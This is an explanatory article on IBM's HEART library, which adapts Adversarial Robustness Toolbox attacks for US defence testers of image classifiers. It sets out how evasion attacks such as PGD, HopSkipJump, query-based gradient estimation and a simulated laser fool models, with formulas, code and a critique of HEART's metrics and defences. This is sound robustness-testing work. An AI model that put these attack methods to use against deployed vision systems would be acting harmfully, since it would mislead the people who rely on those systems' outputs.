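# IBM's HEART library for testing image models against adversarial attacks

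## Adversarial attacks, IBM's toolbox and the Pentagon's testing programme

The Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) is an open-source Python library for testing how image-recognition models perform when someone deliberately tampers with their input. IBM Research developed it for engineers who test AI models for the US Department of Defense. It gives them a selection of attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an older and much larger library that IBM started in 2018. HEART makes these attacks compatible with the other tools of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that develops software for testing AI. HEART's documentation describes the library as a curated subset of ART for defence use, and DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, the page for a 2025 conference talk, gives drones and surveillance as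 examples.

### How an adversarial attack works

Suppose a drone photographs a road, and a classifier (a model that assigns each image one label from a fixed list) gives a 92% probability that the picture shows a truck. Now suppose an attacker edits the image file before the classifier receives it, raising some pixel values and lowering others, none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now gives "truck" 5% and "building" 90%. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and changing a trained model's input to make its output wrong is an evasion attack.

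Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, because random changes mostly cancel out. A much simplified model might multiply every pixel value by a weight and add up the results, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all 196,608 small changes push the total in the same direction. If the changes are random, their net effect is typically equal to only about 443 changes in the same direction (the square root of 196,608). Neural networks are more complex, but many respond to small changes in an image enough like this model for the attack to work.

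*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), IBM's paper on ART, uses C(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x. An untargeted attack looks for a perturbation ρ, a set of changes to the pixel values, that changes the label to any other, so that C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x). A targeted attack fixes a label y in advance and needs C(x + ρ) = y. For example, it might have to make the classifier label a truck as a building. In both cases the attacker tries to keep ρ small.

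The allowed size of the perturbation depends on a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 8 steps in the truck example are about 0.031. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker shift all 196,608 values by that much. Under ℓ2, the same budget allows a shift of that size in only one value, and shifting all of them would take a budget of about 13.9. A robustness score therefore means little without the norm and ε.

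If an attack's perturbation exceeds its budget, ART reduces it to fit. For ℓ∞, it limits each change to at most ε in either direction. For ℓ2, it scales down the whole perturbation by a common factor, which keeps the pattern but weakens it. Finally, it clips the resulting pixel values, since a value above 255 would not make a valid image.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute its gradients, which show the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the model's error, and how steeply. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, takes many small steps along the gradient, bringing the total change back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Nicolae and colleagues write that such an attacker can estimate the gradients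 by sending the model slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, or can attack a surrogate model that they control and hope that the result also fools the real target, as it often does with image classifiers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the parameters.

A test engineer usually has the model on hand and can run white-box attacks that an outside adversary could not. These attacks are a demanding test but a poor guide to how likely a real attack is. Editing the image file also requires access that an adversary may not have. An adversary on the ground may be able to reach only the truck, and would need an attack that works through the camera, such as a printed patch on the truck's roof.

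### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released ART in April 2018 as a library for defending neural networks and for attacking them to test those defences. It grew quickly. Version 0.3.0, which IBM announced at the Black Hat security conference, added a defence against poisoned training data, as IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* explains. Version 1.0 extended the library beyond deep learning and images to conventional models and tabular data, which IBM expected to matter especially to business users. The paper for that version covers eighteen evasion attacks and defences ranging from retraining a model on adversarial examples to compressing images before the model receives them.

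IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* defines the four classes into which ART now sorts threats. Evasion changes a model's behaviour by modifying its input. Poisoning does so by modifying the training data, for example by adding mislabelled trucks to the images from which the drone's classifier learns. Extraction means stealing a model through queries, and inference means attacking the privacy of its training data. According to the Linux Foundation's page on ART, the library has 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, for images, tables, audio and video. HEART's published image tests cover only evasion.

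ART supports a wide range of software because its attacks don't call frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow directly. Instead, the user places a model inside a wrapper object with a few standard methods. A black-box attack needs only a method that returns predictions, so the wrapped object can be any Python function that produces them. White-box attacks need two more methods, one for the gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) and one for the gradients of the class scores. An attack written with these methods runs on every framework that has a suitable wrapper, and HEART builds on this arrangement.

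In July 2020 IBM donated ART to LF AI (now LF AI & Data), the Linux Foundation's arm for open-source AI projects. IBM's team continued to lead its development. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* lists ART as a graduate project, the foundation's label for a mature one.

As of June 2026, the newest version of ART was 1.20.1, dated 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The preceding release, 1.20.0, added support for version 8 and later of YOLO, according to the project's notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors, and the change matters for work on aerial images. The same release dropped TensorFlow 1 and the MXNet framework, although many descriptions of ART, including the Linux Foundation's, list MXNet.

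Those versions also share a security flaw. *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in Debian's public vulnerability tracker, covers ART up to and including 1.20.1. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, loads model files without the PyTorch setting that restricts them to plain weights, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the testing machine. The flaw matters most to testers who use that component on models they did not build.

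IBM developed much of ART under Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a military research programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). VentureBeat reports that this work lasted several years, and ART's PyPI page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, acknowledges a DARPA contract for part of it. GARD aimed to explain in theory why models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks and to develop better defences. IBM worked on it with the contractor Two Six Technologies, the research organisation MITRE and academic groups.

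GARD also produced Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations. ExecutiveGov reported that DARPA released it to the public with a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training material. Armory takes its standard attacks from ART. It scores a model on clean data, then on attacked data, then on attacked data with a defence switched on, to show how much of the lost accuracy the defence restores. GARD has since ended. Two Six Technologies archived Armory's original code in 2024 and continues with a successor, Armory-library.

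Researchers outside the programme used ART too. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested whether attacks on one image classifier also fool another, as the surrogate method requires. Its experiments used an unmodified copy of ART and a slightly modified copy of Foolbox, another attack library, to attack standard networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

Download figures are a rough sign that ART is in steady use. By June 2026, pepy.tech had counted 1.9 million downloads in total and nearly 28,000 in the latest 30 days, though some of these came from automated build systems reinstalling the package. Armory-library is downloaded far less, with 61 downloads in one month according to its Ecosyste.ms profile.

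### JATIC and the office that runs it

GARD was a research programme, while JATIC is meant to get such tools to the people who test AI for the armed services. JATIC belongs to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department renamed in November 2026. *CDAO JATIC*, an account by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes the testing that JATIC was meant to improve as fragmented, with separate military programmes building their own tools and few guarantees that the tools would work together.

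In a February 2024 slide deck, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), CDAO listed three problems: the department's AI testers lacked experience and specialist knowledge, tools were hard to scale across its many computing environments and missions, and few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions. The office wanted to help testers without AI expertise reach what the slides call an "80-90% solution". HEART's *DoD Tutorial* is written for such testers. Its main character, Amelia, learns about HEART from JATIC's website, which she finds during her research.

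JATIC covers only part of the testing that a military AI system needs. The CDAO distinguishes between testing the model, the system around it, how people work with it, and all of these together in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC deals only with the model, because model-testing tools can be used for many missions. It began with image classification and object detection. A JATIC test of the truck classifier therefore leaves out the aircraft, the data link and the analyst, who might recognise the truck even if the model misclassified it.

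The 2024 slides list eleven tools, five of which already existed as open-source projects. IBM's entry at that point was ART itself, not HEART. This selection shows the spread:

| Tool | What it does | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Adversarial attacks and defences | IBM |
| Armory | Evaluations of attacks and defences at scale | Two Six Technologies |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Realistic image degradation, based on models of sensors | Kitware |
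| XAI Toolkit | Maps of the image regions that drive a prediction | Kitware |
| RealLabel | Finds likely labelling errors in a dataset | MORSE Corp |
| Gradient | Produces standard test reports as PowerPoint files | MORSE Corp |

NRTK complements attack libraries such as ART. Both alter images and measure how far a model's performance falls, but NRTK simulates changes that occur in ordinary use, while ART searches for the alteration that does the most harm. A model can perform well on blurred images and still fail when an image contains a perturbation that nobody can see. The suite also includes DataEval, which checks datasets for bias and other faults, and MAITE, a set of shared Python interfaces that lets the tools exchange models and data.

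Companies build these tools under separate contracts. HEART's documentation acknowledges support from the CDAO under Contract No. W519TC-23-9-2037 but gives no value or dates. Armory-library acknowledges a JATIC contract whose number differs only in the last digit, which suggests that the two were awarded at about the same time. In August 2023, Wade (2023) announced an award to two other contractors, MetroStar and Quansight, with a base period of one year. Kitware (2024) reported a one-year, $2.2 million contract for the programme's second phase.

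The Pentagon created the office in charge by a memo of December 2021, as the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and had it report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the office's name has since changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) treats the move as a demotion in effect. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the older centre's first director, said that the message of such a move was "loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Supporters expected closer ties between research and deployment.

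The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a September presidential order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The department said existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption.

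JATIC presumably falls under that promise, but the announcement does not mention it. In July 2026 the office's website still offered JATIC as a resource for testers, on CDAO's page *Testing and Evaluation*. The site has since moved to a new address and lost much of its detail. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the site listed only two of the office's leaders and that Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the office's current structure. HEART's documentation credits the office under its old name.

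## What HEART adds to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

HEART is a small package, with a 33-kilobyte installation file for version 0.4.4, according to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, the library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI). The code has three modules: attacks, metrics, and estimators, which wrap the model under test. ART performs most of the computation in an evaluation, and HEART connects ART's code to MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), JATIC's shared interfaces.

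### One evaluation, step by step

To test how well the drone's truck classifier withstands PGD, an engineer first wraps the PyTorch network in a HEART class named JaticPyTorchClassifier, specifying the loss function, image size, number of labels and range of valid pixel values. In HEART's source code (2024), this class is a subclass of ART's own PyTorch wrapper, so it inherits the methods that ART's attacks use to compute gradients. HEART also lets JATIC's other tools call the object like a function, passing it a batch of images and getting back a list of predictions.

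HEART has a separate class for object detectors, JaticPyTorchObjectDetector. According to HEART's detector code (2024), this class builds and stores one of ART's detector wrappers and forwards requests to it. The class returns boxes, labels and confidence scores for each image.

The engineer then imports PGD from ART itself, passes it the wrapped classifier and sets the budget and number of steps. An example in HEART's package reference uses a budget of 0.03 and ten steps. HEART's JaticAttack class wraps the attack. It takes a batch of data and returns the attacked images, their labels and a metadata record for each image.

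JaticAttack's norm setting determines how HEART measures the finished perturbation, but doesn't limit the attack. In HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks*, PGD has a budget of 0.1, JaticAttack's norm is 2, and the average perturbation is 33.07. The average can exceed 0.1 because ART's PGD applies its budget to the ℓ∞ norm by default. It can therefore change each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by up to 0.1, giving an ℓ2 norm of up to about 38.8.

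ART works on NumPy arrays, a standard Python format for numerical data, while a JATIC dataset may hold images in another library's format. A HEART function, process_inputs_for_art, converts these images to NumPy arrays. It also separates the images from their labels and metadata, and stops with an error if there are no images or if the numbers of images and labels differ. Both model wrappers call this function before every prediction.

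MAITE's evaluate function then runs the test. It takes a model, a dataset, a metric and, optionally, an augmentation. In machine learning, augmentation usually means adding altered copies of images, such as rotated ones, to the training data. MAITE uses the word for any component that takes a batch of data and returns a modified batch, so a wrapped attack qualifies. The function draws a batch from the dataset, passes it through the attack, gives the attacked images to the model and sends the predictions and true labels to the metric. In outline, the code looks like this:

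```python
classifier = JaticPyTorchClassifier(model=network, loss=loss, nb_classes=6,
                                    clip_values=(0, 1), input_shape=(3, 224, 224))
pgd = ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch(classifier, eps=0.03, max_iter=10)
scores, _, _ = evaluate(model=classifier, dataset=photos, metric=accuracy,
                        augmentation=JaticAttack(pgd, norm=2))
```

Without the augmentation, the same call gives the score on clean images.

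The evaluate function processes one image at a time unless the engineer sets a larger batch size. Batch size mainly affects speed for PGD, which computes a separate perturbation for each image. But a patch attack optimises one patch over all the images it receives. With batches of one, it would presumably make a new patch for every image, which is easier than finding one patch that works on many.

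### What MAITE requires

MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) defines five kinds of component: datasets, dataloaders (which deliver data in batches), models, augmentations and metrics. A dataset must give its length and return any item by its index. Each item consists of an image, a target and metadata that includes an identifier.

For a classifier, the target is a list with one number per label. If the labels are building, truck and vessel, the true target for a photo of a truck is [0, 1, 0], and the prediction might be [0.05, 0.9, 0.05]. For a detector, the target holds boxes, labels and scores. A model must accept a batch of images and return a batch of targets. A metric must have separate methods for taking in predictions and true targets, computing the score, and clearing the stored results.

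A tool's classes are compatible with MAITE if they have methods with the right names and types. The tool's developers don't have to build them on MAITE's classes, or even import MAITE. A type checker, which inspects code without running it, can confirm that the methods match before anyone starts a test.

According to MAITE's design statement, the interfaces are meant to replace the makeshift conversion code that people otherwise write whenever they combine two tools. If four tools each had their own format, five models would need up to 20 adapters. With a shared format, nine are enough, one for each model and one for each tool.

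NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* explains that NRTK, JATIC's tool for realistic image degradation, also offers its changes as MAITE augmentations. The engineer can therefore test the truck classifier on clean, blurred and attacked photos by changing a single argument. The scores are directly comparable because the original photos and the metric stay the same.

A blur filter needs no access to the model, but PGD needs the model's gradients, and MAITE only requires models to supply predictions. If another JATIC tool has wrapped a classifier for MAITE, the engineer still has to wrap the underlying network with HEART before running PGD. The attack keeps using that network's gradients even if the engineer passes a different classifier to evaluate. The score then shows only whether the attack transfers, and the second classifier will usually look more robust than under a direct attack.

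HEART's metrics also depart from the interface. In HEART's metrics code (2024), the method that takes in results accepts only predictions and targets, but MIT's overview requires it to accept metadata too. An example in the same code imports evaluate from a different part of MAITE than the overview does. HEART's developers probably wrote this code for an earlier version of MAITE, and using it with a newer version is likely to cause errors.

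The label formats also differ. HEART's accuracy metric needs each true label as a single number, such as 1 for truck, while MAITE prescribes a list with one value per possible label, so the engineer has to convert the labels first. Without conversion, ten photos with six possible labels would give the metric 60 values to match with ten predictions. A type checker could miss this mismatch because both forms can be arrays.

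The metric that combines accuracy with perturbation size is unsuited to `evaluate` because it needs the clean predictions and the attack's metadata before it can start, and each new batch overwrites the previous result. The guide to white-box attacks avoids this problem by not using `evaluate`. It runs the attack on all the images, calls the classifier on the resulting images and then uses the metric once.

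### Inherited, adapted and new code

PGD and the adversarial patch attack come from ART unchanged, as do the defences, since HEART has no module for them. In HEART's release notes, "support" for a feature can mean that the developers made ART's code work with HEART's wrappers and added demonstrations. Version 0.4.0 added this kind of support for an attack on a network's internal features, a black-box patch attack and the object detector Faster R-CNN. The notes link to ART's implementation of each one. They are reproduced in *Heart-library*, a page by Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities.

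HEART changes three attacks more substantially, all of them black-box methods. One simulates a laser beam across the picture and varies the beam's wavelength, angle, position and width until the label changes. ART's version rejects images in PyTorch's usual layout, which stores the three colour channels before the height and width. HEART's laser attack code (2024) removes the check that rejects these images, rearranges each image for ART's functions and restores the original order afterwards, but keeps the same search method.

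The query-efficient black-box attack contains more new code. A HEART class estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image, 20 times by default, and comparing the model's outputs. ART's fast gradient method, a simpler method related to PGD, then uses the estimate to change the image. The attack has a setting for targeted mode, but HEART's code for the attack (2024) never passes on the labels it receives, so an engineer who wants to make a model label trucks as buildings can't set "building" as the target.

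HopSkipJump needs only the model's final label for each image. HEART's version probably exists to keep a record of the attack, because one of HEART's metrics works only with HopSkipJump and reads the number of queries and the size of the perturbation from that record. HEART's attack reference describes the HopSkipJump class as a laser attack, which is a copying error.

HEART has five metrics. Two are thin wrappers around Torchmetrics, an existing library of scores for PyTorch models. They compute accuracy for classifiers and mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors. The other three are HEART's own. One measures perturbation size, and another measures HopSkipJump's queries. The third gives, for each label, the share of successful attacks whose perturbation exceeded a given size. An engineer could use it to check whether disguising trucks takes smaller changes than disguising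 buildings.

IBM also advertises HEART's metadata as quality assurance for assessments. The metadata records what an attack did to each image. It can include the size of the perturbation or, for a patch attack, the patch and a mask of its shape. This helps a second tester check the result.

HEART gives every wrapped model and every metric an identifier, which it generates at random unless the engineer supplies one. Without one, the same classifier gets a new identifier each time someone wraps it, so a team that wants to trace a score back to a particular model has to assign the identifiers itself.

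Much of what IBM adds is teaching material. HEART's *Example Notebooks* lists ten notebooks that mix explanations with runnable code, seven for all testers and three for advanced ones. IBM also provides step-by-step guides, a tutorial and reference cards on PGD and patch attacks. For people who write little code, there is a graphical application made with Gradio, a Python library for web interfaces. An experienced ART user could do without most of this, but JATIC also aims to reach testers who have never run an attack.

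### What HEART leaves out

The documentation for HEART 0.7.0 lists only one package of attacks, for evasion. It lists no modules for poisoning, extraction or inference, the other three classes of threat that ART covers. HEART's model wrappers support only image models in PyTorch, while ART also supports other kinds of data and other frameworks.

HEART runs on top of ART, so anyone who installs it also gets the ART attacks that HEART leaves out. An engineer can use ART directly to check whether someone could have slipped mislabelled trucks into the training data, but without HEART's guides, wrappers or metrics. HEART's introduction presents the smaller selection as an advantage, calling it an "essential subset" for testers. This does make the library easier to learn, but a tester who relies on HEART alone could overlook threats other than evasion.

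The introduction doesn't explain the word "hardened" in the library's name. In computing, hardening a system usually means closing off ways to attack it, and some of HEART's maintenance fits that meaning. Version 0.4.4, for example, addressed known vulnerabilities in the packages HEART uses and added automated type checking. IBM also describes HEART as "operation-ready", so "hardened" may mean that this version of ART is prepared for military testers.

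Even as a description of the software, "hardened" needs some qualification. When HEART's detector class loads a local model file for a Faster R-CNN or DETR detector, it doesn't set PyTorch's option to load only plain weights. The same omission caused the security flaw in ART's Kubeflow component. PyTorch has turned this option on by default since version 2.6, so the risk is mainly to testers with older installations who open model files from untrusted sources.

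Running an attack through HEART doesn't change how vulnerable the truck classifier is, so the library's name doesn't describe the models under test. To make the classifier more robust, the engineer has to add a defence from ART or retrain the network, and then test it again.

### Releases, maintenance and use

IBM publishes HEART on PyPI and GitHub. IBM's *Legal* (2024), the licence page in the documentation, puts the library under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Version 0.3.1 was on PyPI by May 2024, and by July 2026 the documentation had reached version 0.7.0. Safety's copies of the release notes carry no dates, but they show what changed between versions 0.3.3 and 0.5.0:

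| HEART version | Main changes | Move to a new MAITE version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.3 | Workaround for an installation problem in ART | None listed |
| 0.4.0 | Reworked core library, mAP, two more attacks, Faster R-CNN | 0.5.0 |
| 0.4.1 | Images accepted as sequences of arrays from different libraries | 0.6.0 |
| 0.4.2 | Support for Python 3.11 | None listed |
| 0.4.3 | One common class for all detectors | None listed |
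| 0.4.4 | Fixes for vulnerable dependencies, type checking | None listed |
| 0.5.0 | Metadata on all components, support for further PyTorch detectors | 0.7.0 |

Much of this work went into keeping up with MAITE. The move to MAITE 0.5.0 came with a rewrite of the core library, all the notebooks and the Gradio application. Version 0.5.0 of HEART also corrected the output of its attacks and classifiers, which had not matched MAITE's rules. MAITE has kept changing, and XAITK, a JATIC tool that explains models' predictions, has since moved to MAITE 0.8.1. A shared interface saves conversion code only while the tools use compatible versions of it, so they have to be updated as it changes.

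HEART also depends on ART's maintainers. Version 0.3.2 had a known problem with setuptools, a standard package for building and installing Python software, because of an open issue in ART. According to an older copy of Safety's *Heart-library*, HEART's developers worked around the problem in version 0.3.3 by requiring a setuptools version below 70.0.0, and planned to lift the limit once ART had resolved the issue. Until then, engineers could not install HEART in the same environment as a tool that needed a newer setuptools.

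Because HEART depends on ART, it also benefits when ART improves. HEART lists YOLO detectors up to version 12 as supported, and all the YOLO models use the ART wrapper that release 1.20.0 updated.

There is little public evidence of who uses HEART. Neither IBM's PyPI page nor the DATAWorks page for the 2025 conference talk lists any military users. The CDAO has at least contributed data as well as money, since HEART's guides use aerial photos from a dataset published under the office's name. Use inside the Pentagon could also be hard to detect, because testers on closed networks may install HEART from internal copies, which PyPI's download counts don't include.

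## Testing image classifiers with HEART

PGD is the main attack in HEART's guides to testing classifiers. It starts from the original photo and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves up or down by the same step size, α. The projection Π then brings every value back within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range.

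Suppose one value in the truck photo is 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and each step is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. The other values move at the same time, which changes the gradient, so some values reverse direction.

In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, such as "building", and the plus sign becomes a minus, so each step lowers the loss for that label. In HEART, the engineer replaces the labels in the dataset with the target and turns on the attack's targeted setting. HEART's white-box guide does this with "oil tanker" as the target, but doesn't report how often the attack succeeded. The guide suggests that a targeted attack can converge faster. However, a targeted attack has a stricter goal, because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

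PGD can also begin from a random point within the budget, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes. Several random starts help when a search from the original photo gets stuck, but HEART's guides don't use them.

### Attacks that need no gradients

A contractor might give testers a program that returns only labels, which rules out PGD. The three attacks listed in HEART's *Attack Types* are all black-box methods.

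HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. In HEART's HopSkipJump code (2024), an untargeted attack on the truck photo works like this:

1. Generate random noise until the classifier gives it a label other than "truck".
2. Blend the noise with the photo, and search for the blend closest to the photo that still gets a wrong label.
3. Send the classifier slightly altered copies of this blend. The copies that lose the label "truck" and those that regain it show roughly which direction leads away from "truck".
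4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the result gets a wrong label.
5. Blend the result with the photo again, which usually gives a wrongly labelled image closer to the original, and repeat from step 3.

By default, the attack queries the model with 100 altered copies of the photo in the first round, and the number of copies grows with the square root of the round number. Over the default 50 rounds, that comes to nearly 24,000 queries per photo.

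HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* uses far fewer altered copies, with one in each of the first three rounds and ten in the hundredth. It also tries only one noise image per photo as a starting point. For most of the ten photos, the classifier gave the noise the same label as the photo, so the attack stopped and returned the photo unchanged. A tester who missed the warnings could mistake these failed searches for robustness. Trying more noise images may not help if the classifier gives them all the same label, but the code also accepts a real photo with a different label as a starting point.

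The query-efficient attack estimates the gradient from random noise patterns and needs the model's probabilities as well as its label. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the loss and away from those that lower it. The attack then takes a single signed step along the estimate. HEART's gradient estimator (2024) uses 20 patterns by default, which can give only a rough estimate for a photo with 150,528 values. More patterns improve the estimate but require more queries.

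The budget also has to match the pixel scale. The default of 0.3 is a very large change on a scale from 0 to 1. But an example in HEART's package reference sets a budget of 0.2 for images on a scale from 0 to 255, so no pixel value can change by a full step. Saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase the attack's changes.

The laser-beam attack searches by trial and error for a beam that changes the classifier's label. According to HEART's laser code, it starts with a random beam and tries raising or lowering its wavelength (which sets the colour), angle, position and width. It keeps a change if the classifier's confidence in the correct label doesn't rise. It stops when the label changes or the steps run out, and can then start again with another random beam.

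In the black-box guide, this attack reduced accuracy on ten photos from 0.8 to 0.5, using five steps and up to ten random beams per photo. The mean ℓ2 change was 28.5, but that average probably includes unchanged photos, because the attack returns the original when it fails. If the five photos that the network still classified correctly were the failures, the beams changed the other five by about 57 on average. The attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so it can make large ones within a narrow strip. IBM's example is digital and doesn't test whether a real laser pointed at a camera would have the same effect.

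### How HEART scores an attack

HEART's metrics code defines three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly afterwards. Adversarial accuracy is the share of the initially correct images that it still classifies correctly after the attack.

Suppose the truck classifier gets 8 of 10 images right before an attack and 3 of those 8 right after it, while the other two stay wrong. Its clean accuracy is 0.8, its robust accuracy is 0.3 and its adversarial accuracy is 3/8, or 0.375. If the attack also causes the classifier to get one of the other two right, robust accuracy rises to 0.4, but adversarial accuracy stays at 0.375.

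Robust accuracy, HEART's default, reflects both the model's ordinary mistakes and those caused by the attack. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 0.4 that loses no correct predictions to an attack would have a robust accuracy of only 0.4, but an adversarial accuracy of 1.0.

HEART also reports the mean perturbation size. Its AutoAttack guide describes this as the average over images that fooled the model, but the code averages over all images. An attack that makes large changes to a few images and fails on the rest can therefore appear to make only small changes.

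The robustness-bias metric compares labels by the size of the perturbations in successful attacks. Suppose HopSkipJump fools the classifier on four trucks, with perturbations of 2, 3, 4 and 9, and on four buildings, with perturbations of 6, 8, 11 and 12. At a threshold of 5, the metric is 0.25 for trucks and 1.0 for buildings, because one of the four trucks and all four buildings needed a larger perturbation. HEART repeats this for 100 thresholds by default, which gives a curve for each label. The curve for trucks falls sooner, so the classifier was easier to fool on trucks.

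The metric ignores failed attacks, so the truck curve would look the same if the attack had also failed on 96 other trucks. If the engineer supplies the true labels, the metric also counts an attack as successful when the model had already misclassified the photo before the attack. The metric suits HopSkipJump, which is designed to shrink its perturbations, better than PGD, which often uses most of its perturbation budget even when a smaller change would be enough.

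### PGD and AutoAttack on overhead photos

The white-box guide runs PGD on ten photos from a subset of xView, a public collection of satellite images. The subset has six labels: building, construction site, engineering vehicle, fishing vessel, oil tanker and vehicle lot. The model is a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 steps, PGD reduced its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.0, and the mean ℓ2 change was 33.07.

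That average is 85% of the largest ℓ2 change the budget allows for a photo of this size (0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8). The guide also sets the step size to 0.1, so a single step can take a value to the edge of the budget.

This budget is large by research standards. It allows a change of 25.5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The benchmarks compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) allow 8 steps for the small CIFAR images and 4 for ImageNet, so HEART's example allows about three times the CIFAR budget and six times the ImageNet one. An ordinary network with no defence would probably fail such a test. The sample is also so small that a network with a true robust accuracy of 20% would score zero on the ten random photos about one time in nine. The example confirms that the attack works, but comparing two networks would take a smaller budget and far more photos.

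IBM published results from larger runs in *Projected Gradient Descent*, a HEART reference card. The runs used aerial photos from LADI-v2, a dataset from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. On 10,000 photos, PGD reduced a small classifier's accuracy from 81.3% to 46.3% and a large one's more sharply, from 81.7% to 33.9%. The card doesn't give the attack's perturbation budget or number of steps, so these scores can't be compared with results from elsewhere.

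The runs are meant mainly to help testers plan computing time. For the small classifier, 10,000 photos took over nine hours on an ordinary processor and 28 minutes on a graphics processor. But the graphics processor still took 23 minutes for 1,000 photos, and the card includes no explanation for this.

HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack* combines several attacks on the same ResNet-18. The code loads photos from xView, although the text names a different dataset, VisDrone. The guide runs PGD with ten settings, five that vary the step size and five that vary the number of steps, all with a budget of 0.1. On five photos, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0, and the mean change to the photos was 22.38.

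The attack succeeded on one photo with ten steps of 0.001, which together can change a pixel value by at most 0.01. That is about 2.5 on a scale of 255, less than even the ImageNet budget. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the drop to zero at 0.1, though it comes from a single photo.

The guide also lists the "best" attack for each photo. All of these come from the first three settings in the list, so HEART probably stopped at the first setting that worked. If so, a later setting might have worked with a smaller change to the photo.

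In research, AutoAttack usually means a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

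This variety matters because some defences make a model's gradients useless without making the model more robust. HEART's ten settings all use the same kind of gradient, so such a defence could defeat them all, though Square Attack could still succeed. HEART's guide mentions the default set of attacks in ART's AutoAttack class but leaves that option switched off.

PGD alone gives higher accuracy scores than the full AutoAttack set, even on models trained to resist attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for both on 1,000 ImageNet photos with a budget of 4/255. A WideResNet-50 had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. For ten other networks, the gap was 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points. Scores from HEART's ten-setting example therefore shouldn't be compared with published AutoAttack scores.

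### Defences for classifiers

HEART's *How to Create Defenses* tries several defences on 12 xView photos. PGD has a budget of 0.03 here, close to the usual 8/255. All the defences in this table come from ART:

| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on attacked images | 0.75 | 0.58 on old attacks, 0.33 on new ones |
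| JPEG compression | Compresses each image before classification | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total variation minimisation | Rebuilds each image from fewer of its values | Not measured | 0.67 |
| Defensive distillation | Trains a second network on the first one's probabilities | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Each photo accounts for about 0.08, so some of these differences are only one or two photos. The guide also leaves PGD's step size at 0.1, more than three times the budget, so most values can only jump between the two edges of the budget. Smaller steps would probably fool the undefended network more often.

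Only the adversarial-training example repeats the attack on the defended network. The other robust scores come from images generated with PGD against the undefended network, and an attacker who knew about the defence could probably lower these scores further. For distillation, PGD also ran for five steps instead of ten, so the distillation score of 0.42 isn't directly comparable with the 0.33 for no defence.

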